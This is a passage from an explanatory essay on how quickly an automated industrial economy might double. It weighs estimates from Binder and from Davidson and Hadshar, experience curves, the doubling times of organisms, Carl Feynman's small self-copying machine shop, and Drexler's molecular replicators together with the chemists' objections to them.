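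The program uses the oldest tables for most heavy industrial products and the 1987 tables for most machinery. The older data are weaker. Binder had to use 1963 figures for the mix of equipment in 1947, and he assumes that running around the clock would help old plants as much as modern ones. Steel from 1947 may also not meet the requirements of a modern motor or machine tool.

The method also misses some opportunities because it can't combine a labour-intensive layout from 1947 with today's better machines, as engineers would. It does show that capital-light production was practical on a national scale, which is stronger evidence than an extrapolated elasticity, but the exact growth rate remains very uncertain.

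### How much to rely on four to eight months

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Removing the costs of human staff, the change he trusts most, accounts for only a third of the increase from 0.68 to 1.28 per year. He is less sure about management, equipment life and the elasticity. Adding the most comparable older methods is enough to raise the rate above 1 per year, so the slow end of the range has much better support than the fast end.

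Energy is a larger problem than any of these doubts. With today's solar panels, electricity alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year, however efficient the rest of industry became. A doubling time of four to eight months therefore requires fossil fuels or a power system that takes much less energy to build, such as one based on lightweight film panels. Binder has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for the redesigned economy.

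The range also applies only if people consume none of the output. If they consumed half of it, the doubling time would be roughly 8 to 17 months.

### Learning from experience

None of these changes requires an invention. Trammell and Korinek find that automating research as well as production would speed up growth further, though automating research alone might not be enough.

Forecasters often predict improvement with the experience curve, also called Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Davidson and Hadshar could not find trustworthy data for robots, so they collected figures for other industries. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

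| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots | 1 | 50% |

The figures for agriculture, the whole economy and chips count doublings of total research spending rather than of products made. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research would double whenever the number of robots does. The figure for robots comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which doesn't provide its raw data. That figure seems implausible over a long period. If a $100,000 robot halved in price with each doubling, after ten doublings it would cost less than $100, which is probably less than the price of its battery and motors.

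Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. They think this would probably happen every one to five doublings. The table below shows a case in the middle of that range, where the first doubling takes 12 months and the growth rate doubles every three doublings. The last column assumes that half the capital never gets cheaper.

| Doubling | All capital improves | Half of the capital improves |
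|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Fourth | 6 months | 9 months |
| Seventh | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| Tenth | 1.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Time for all ten | 4.4 years | 7.2 years |

Ten doublings would take ten years without learning. Learning shortens this by almost three years even when only half of the capital improves, but the other half keeps the doubling time from falling below six months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure with a slower learning rate could hold back growth.

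Robots and computing make up so little of the capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that a steep learning curve for robots would do little to speed up growth unless buildings, furnaces and power stations also became cheaper. The estimate of one to five doublings is therefore more plausible for robots alone than for a whole industrial base.

Gains from learning would also come later for these older products, because so many of them already exist. If copper output doubled every year, for example, the total ever mined would take more than four and a half years to double. But makers have built so few humanoids that the total could double many times in a few years.

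Delays would also matter more. If new capital always took six months to start producing, the tenth doubling in the middle column would take about four months rather than six weeks. Learning would have to speed up construction as well as lower costs.

No experience curve can continue forever. In the middle column, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within the first five years. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive calculation extends their learning rates over a billionfold increase in robots and gives a doubling time of less than a second.

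### Whether learning can keep up with growth

Past records make it hard to tell whether costs fell because firms produced more or because of other changes over time, such as advances in science. If an industry's output doubled every five years and its costs halved every 15, the records would fit equally well with costs halving every three doublings of output or every 15 years regardless of output. If output instead doubled every year, costs would halve in three years under the first explanation but would still take 15 under the second.

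Humanoids provide a small test. Davidson and Hadshar cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs recently fell by 40% a year, compared with the 15% to 20% the bank had expected. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, so if the 40% figure applies to humanoids, their cost halves about every 2.7 doublings of production. That is close to the number of doublings it takes in the whole economy, even though humanoid output is growing much faster. But costs often fall quickly when firms move from prototypes to regular production, and humanoid makers can also use cheap motors and batteries developed for other products.

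Automated industry could probably learn faster in some ways. Robots can record every failure, and AI can immediately share a solution with every factory. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note argued that a much more intelligent system would learn more from each doubling than people do. Binder expects AI workers to vastly outnumber people within a few doublings and to develop technology that transforms production.

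More intelligence would help less with tests that take a long time to run. Davidson and Hadshar note that a lack of physical infrastructure could delay some research until industry has expanded. Robots could then test a thousand bearings in parallel, but measuring a year of wear would still take a year unless engineers could speed up the wear. Heat or heavier loads can do this for some parts, though they may also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

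If industry doubled every six months, three-quarters of the machines in use at the end of a year-long test would have been built after it started. A flaw the test revealed could therefore already be in most of them. Equipment designed to last only a year or two would need shorter tests and would soon be due for replacement anyway.

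## What living things and molecular machines show about copying speed

Bacteria can double in minutes and fruit flies in about a day, so physics allows copying far faster than once a year. But organisms don't make steel, chips or power lines, and much of their speed comes from being small. Small machine tools could gain some of that speed too. A machine shop designed at a fifth of normal size might copy itself in about five weeks, if people supplied the electronics, steel and power. Machines that build with single molecules might take less than an hour, but nobody has built one that can copy itself.

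### How fast organisms double

| Organism | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | about 10 minutes | rich broth at 37°C |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | about 20 minutes | rich broth at 37°C |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | a couple of hours | warm water, bright light, ample carbon dioxide |
| Fastest duckweed | about 30 hours | nutrient solution under lamps |
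| Fruit fly | about 1 day | 29°C, unlimited food, no deaths |
| Rat | 6 to 7 weeks | good conditions |

The figures for bacteria and duckweed are standard laboratory values, and the algae figure comes from Binder. The last two come from Davidson and Hadshar. They took the rat figure from an Indian school textbook, which gives a growth rate of 0.015 per day, or a doubling time of 46 days.

Their fruit fly figure is calculated rather than measured. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. One pair could therefore become 202 adults in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. The lag equation for building delays gives almost the same answer. With 50 daughters a day and a lag of seven days, growth is 0.63 per day and the doubling time is 1.1 days. Halving the number of eggs would add only about four hours to the doubling time, while halving the time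 to adulthood would cut it by about 11 hours. Real populations grow more slowly because many eggs and larvae die.

### What sets the pace in a cell

Ribosomes are molecular machines that make a cell's proteins by joining amino acids into chains. A bacterial ribosome can join up to about 20 amino acids a second, and its own proteins contain about 7,500, so it could make the protein for a second ribosome in just over six minutes.

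Ribosomes also have to make every other protein in the cell. If they spend a quarter of their time on new ribosomes, their number grows at 0.25/375 per second, and

doubling time = 0.693 × 375/0.25 ≈ 1,040 seconds, or 17 minutes.

*E. coli* comes close to this. The calculation is the same as for capital turnover, with ribosomes as the capital.

*E. coli* can double about every 20 minutes, even though it takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA. It does this by starting new copies before it has finished the last one, so a newborn cell already contains partly copied DNA for its descendants. If an economy doubled faster than mines and chip plants could be built, builders would likewise have to start them more than one doubling before they were needed.

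Energy can also limit growth. Bacteria in broth get sugar and amino acids ready-made, but algae have to capture light. Suppose a pond receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and the algae in it store 5% of that energy as new growth. That is 0.86 MJ per square metre each day, enough for about 43 grams of dry algae at 20 MJ/kg. Algae at a density of 43 grams per square metre could double in a day, but at 430 grams they would need ten days. Algae can double every few hours only while they are too sparse to use most of the light.

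### From fruit flies to factories

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots might eventually multiply. They exclude bacteria as too simple to rebuild an economy and consider animals with brains, which can act on what they sense. Fly populations can double in days. Rats are stronger and have more complex brains, so they are the more cautious comparison. From these examples, they suggest days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. Robots might reach the largest number the Earth can support before the technology allows such speed. To address this, they extrapolate experience curves to that limit, which gives a doubling time of a few hours in their median case.

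The term "upper bound" is too strong for this evidence. A fast organism shows that its own speed is possible, but not that nothing can go faster or that a machine with different abilities could go as fast. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge one such difference: nobody can program a fruit fly. They suggest that self-copying machines could follow instructions from AI, or have instincts that make them stop copying and start building at the right time.

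A reader of Davidson and Hadshar's note proposed engineering fly-like creatures that could later merge into large biological robots, much as a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. If a thousand of them, weighing 1 mg each, doubled in number every two days, they would reach a billion tonnes in 100 days, enough for 10 billion robots of 100 kg each.

But the last doubling would add 500 million tonnes in two days. The world's grain harvest is about 3 billion tonnes a year, or 16 million tonnes every two days. If a kilogram of flies took a kilogram of grain, the flies would outgrow the harvest about six doublings before the end. After that, they could multiply only as fast as people or machines expanded the food supply. Another reader objected that designing such creatures would require an extremely advanced understanding of biology, and that an AI with that understanding would make industrial growth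 irrelevant.

Materials are the largest difference. Binder accepts that algae double within hours, but argues that nothing like them could power an economy, because they can't generate electricity, maintain large, stable structures or carry energy over long distances. Trees do build large, strong structures, but they take years.

Dry biomass contains about 20 MJ/kg, more than the roughly 13 MJ/kg needed to make steel, so low-energy materials do not explain why organisms reproduce quickly. But cells work in water at low temperatures, and no known organism smelts iron or grows silicon crystals. An industrial base that copied itself as fast as flies do would still need furnaces and chip plants, or substitutes for steel and chips that cells could grow.

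### Why small machines copy faster

If a cutting tool moves at the same speed in a large machine and a small one, the small machine finishes each cut sooner because the tool has less distance to cover. Suppose a machine shrinks to a fifth of its length in every direction. Each cut takes a fifth of the time and removes 1/125 of the material, so the machine processes 1/25 as much material per hour. But it weighs only 1/125 as much, so it can process its own weight five times as fast.

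In general, copying time rises in proportion to length, and so to the cube root of mass. Freitas and Merkle describe the same rule for a proposed factory in which small machines make parts for larger ones. Doubling the factory's length multiplies its mass by eight but its output by only four, so it takes twice as long to produce its own mass. Among living things, copying time rises with roughly the fourth root of mass. A thousandfold increase in mass multiplies copying time by about 5.6 for an organism and by ten for the factory. The usual explanation is the branching of blood vessels and similar networks. The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall showed that a factory with similar branching could in principle match the biological rule, but he cautioned that nobody had designed real machinery that way.

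### Carl Feynman's machine shop

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kg. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall, a lathe, a milling machine, a small oven and other tools, and an AI system in a distant data centre controls it. People supply a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts. In about a month, the machine turns these into a second shed and a can of scrap.

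Feynman first estimated the labor needed to build the machines in a full-size shop. He subtracted the cost of the steel from the machines' price and treated the rest as wages. This came to about a year's work for one machinist, and a professional machinist he consulted gave a similar figure. He then adjusted this estimate in three ways.

| Change | Effect on copying time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One machinist in a full-size shop | – | 1 year |
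| Robots work without stopping | 4 times shorter | 3 months |
| Robots are clumsier than people | 2 times longer | 6 months |
| Everything is five times smaller | 5 times shorter | 5 weeks |

Shrinking is therefore the largest single gain, but on its own it would give ten weeks rather than five.

The one-year starting point measures labour rather than machine capacity. One machinist can't keep every tool busy, so adding robot arms might shorten the time. However, Feynman acknowledges that he may have overlooked special machines that save a lot of labour in making machine tools today.

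The imported parts are a bigger problem. Feynman estimates that steel makes up 92% of the material's weight, lubricant and cutting fluid 6%, and everything else, including electronics, only 2%. A reader replied that effort would be a better measure than weight, because the electronics and other imports are much harder to make than the steel parts. Measuring closure by mass has the same weakness.

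In Feynman's most ambitious scenario, one machine on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic becomes a thousand after a year and a billion after three. The last doubling would need 500 million one-kilogram packages of imported parts in five weeks. That is about 5 billion a year, roughly four times the number of smartphones made worldwide each year.

Each shed also draws 3 kilowatts continuously. Doubling every five weeks means growing at a rate of 7.2 per year, but the energy from today's solar panels can't expand the supply of panels faster than 0.64 per year. Sheds that relied on such panels would soon have to wait for power. Feynman suggests windmills instead but has not worked out what tools and materials they would need.

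### What does not speed up with shrinking

Some equipment works worse when it is small. Electric motors have to be larger relative to the machines they drive. An oven a fifth as long, wide and tall has five times as much surface for its volume, so it loses heat faster. Small batches of molten steel also lose heat faster, and Feynman guesses that a steel mill should melt at least a cubic metre at a time. One such mill could supply about 15,000 sheds, so the small economy would need some large equipment fairly early.

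Other steps take the same time at any size. Concrete hardens no faster in a small factory, and a small truck driving at normal speed takes as long as a large one to bring ore from a mine 1,000 km away. Chip-making gains little from smaller machines because the patterns are already tiny, and the wavelength of the light that prints them doesn't shrink with the machine.

These exceptions can remove much of the benefit. If a fifth of the work in Feynman's shop did not speed up, shrinking would cut the copying time to 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36 of its full-size value, instead of 0.2. The shop would then take more than nine weeks to copy itself, rather than five.

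Tiny machines would also eventually have to make full-size goods. Feynman's answer is to multiply the machines at the smallest practical size and build larger ones only near the end. Suppose each full-size shop weighs as much as 125 small ones. Growing from one full-size shop to a thousand would take ten doublings, or five years at six months per doubling. Growing from one small shop to the same total weight would take 17 doublings, but only about 88 weeks.

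The small shops could then build shops twice their size, those would build shops twice as large again, and those would build full-size ones. If each generation made its own weight in larger machines, the three steps would take 5, 10 and 21 weeks. The whole process would take about 2.4 years, less than half as long, even though it started with less than a hundredth of the machinery. This assumes that steel, power and electronics never run short.

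### A survey of replicators

Freitas and Merkle plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine real or proposed machines. Their trendline is

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kg)^(1/4).

The table compares this with the times designers gave for four machines. Carl Feynman's shop is a later design that was not in the survey. Auxons are solar-powered machines that would copy themselves in a desert.

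| Replicator | Mass | Time from the trendline | Designers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxon | 20 kg | 14 months | 5 months |
| Carl Feynman's shop | 50 kg | 18 months | 5 weeks |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 10 years | 1 year |
| Freitas's self-copying space probe | 443 tonnes | 15 years | 54 years |

Freitas and Merkle say that the auxon, the lunar factory and the probe all lie close to the line. They do on a chart that covers nearly 20 orders of magnitude in mass, but the lunar factory's time is a tenth of what the formula gives. None of these times was measured, so the chart can't show that real machines follow the same rule as animals.

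One machine in the survey did work, a LEGO robot that assembled copies of itself. It copied itself unusually fast for its size, but it was also comparatively simple. Copying time depends on a machine's mass and also on how much the machine has to make from raw material.

The trendline also measures how long an individual takes to reproduce, which can differ from a population's doubling time. For a 1 mg fruit fly, it gives 6.5 days, close to the seven days a fly needs to become an adult. But a fly population can double in about a day because each female lays many eggs.

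### Building with single molecules

Freitas and Merkle recount that in 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman said the laws of physics do not seem to prevent people from arranging things atom by atom. He proposed doing this by having machine shops build ever smaller machine shops. The engineer Eric Drexler later developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would hold reactive molecules and join them at chosen places.

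Drexler's best-known estimate of copying speed, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), is that a replicator of about a billion atoms could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, if its arm placed a million atoms a second. At that rate, one replicator would become 68 billion in ten hours. He based the arm's speed on its tiny size and on the fastest enzymes, which process close to a million molecules a second. If the arm placed only a thousand atoms a second, each copy would take about 12 days. The estimate also assumes that the right molecules are always available and that errors are rare.

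In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a tabletop factory instead, with fixed machines that would make roughly the factory's own weight in products every hour.

Freitas and Merkle also use 1,000 seconds as a typical figure for such machines. They calculate that capacity could grow a millionfold in about two and a half days, but that growth takes only about 20 doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each would take less than six hours. A more serious problem is that their own proposed molecular assembler is far slower and, by their account, would have to copy itself at least a thousand times faster to match living things of its size. They still think molecular machines could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient than organisms, but would use more power per gram and so produce more waste heat.

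Even very fast molecular machines would still be limited by energy. Binder argues that a molecular economy would need much the same batteries and cables as any other if it stored power overnight and sent it across a country, so its energy supply would still take weeks to double. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the economy could do all its work where it collected sunlight.

### The chemists' objections

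The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines could not work. He said that a reaction involves many neighbouring atoms, and that controlling each of them would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would be too thick to fit into the space, and atoms would stick to them.

Drexler and his colleagues replied that a machine doesn't have to grip every atom. It could bring one reactive molecule to the right place and let it react by ordinary chemistry, as ribosomes do when they join amino acids. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that such chemistry can't make steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water and resemble a factory more than a cell.

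Ribosomes are good evidence that a machine can assemble molecules to order, but much weaker evidence that a machine working without water could make hard materials. Drexler's speeds depend on a machine of that kind. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council similarly found that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems might reach, and it recommended experiments.

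Drexler's 1,000 seconds is therefore the time one imagined design would take to copy itself if every part worked as intended. It is not a physical limit, meaning a speed that no design could exceed, such as a bound set by the energy supply. It is also not a forecast, which would have to estimate whether and when anyone will build the design.

### What researchers have built

Researchers can perform the basic steps of molecular assembly one at a time. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's name. In 2003, a group in Osaka used mechanical force alone to pull a single silicon atom from a surface and put another in its place. This showed that the "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms stick to the tool moving them, does not always prevent such work.

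In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester built a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took about 12 hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds about 20 a second. The machine could not make any of its own parts, and it used up its supply of amino acids in a single run.

Complete designs have also been scarce. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, Hall noted that there was not even one detailed design for a physical machine that copies itself. Freitas and Merkle's assembler design partly fills this gap, but nobody appears to have built a molecular machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals.

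Drexler's arm would have to work about 40 billion times as fast as the Manchester machine. Two demonstrations with microscope tips and one slow chemical machine do not form a trend, so they give no basis for estimating when such an arm could be built.
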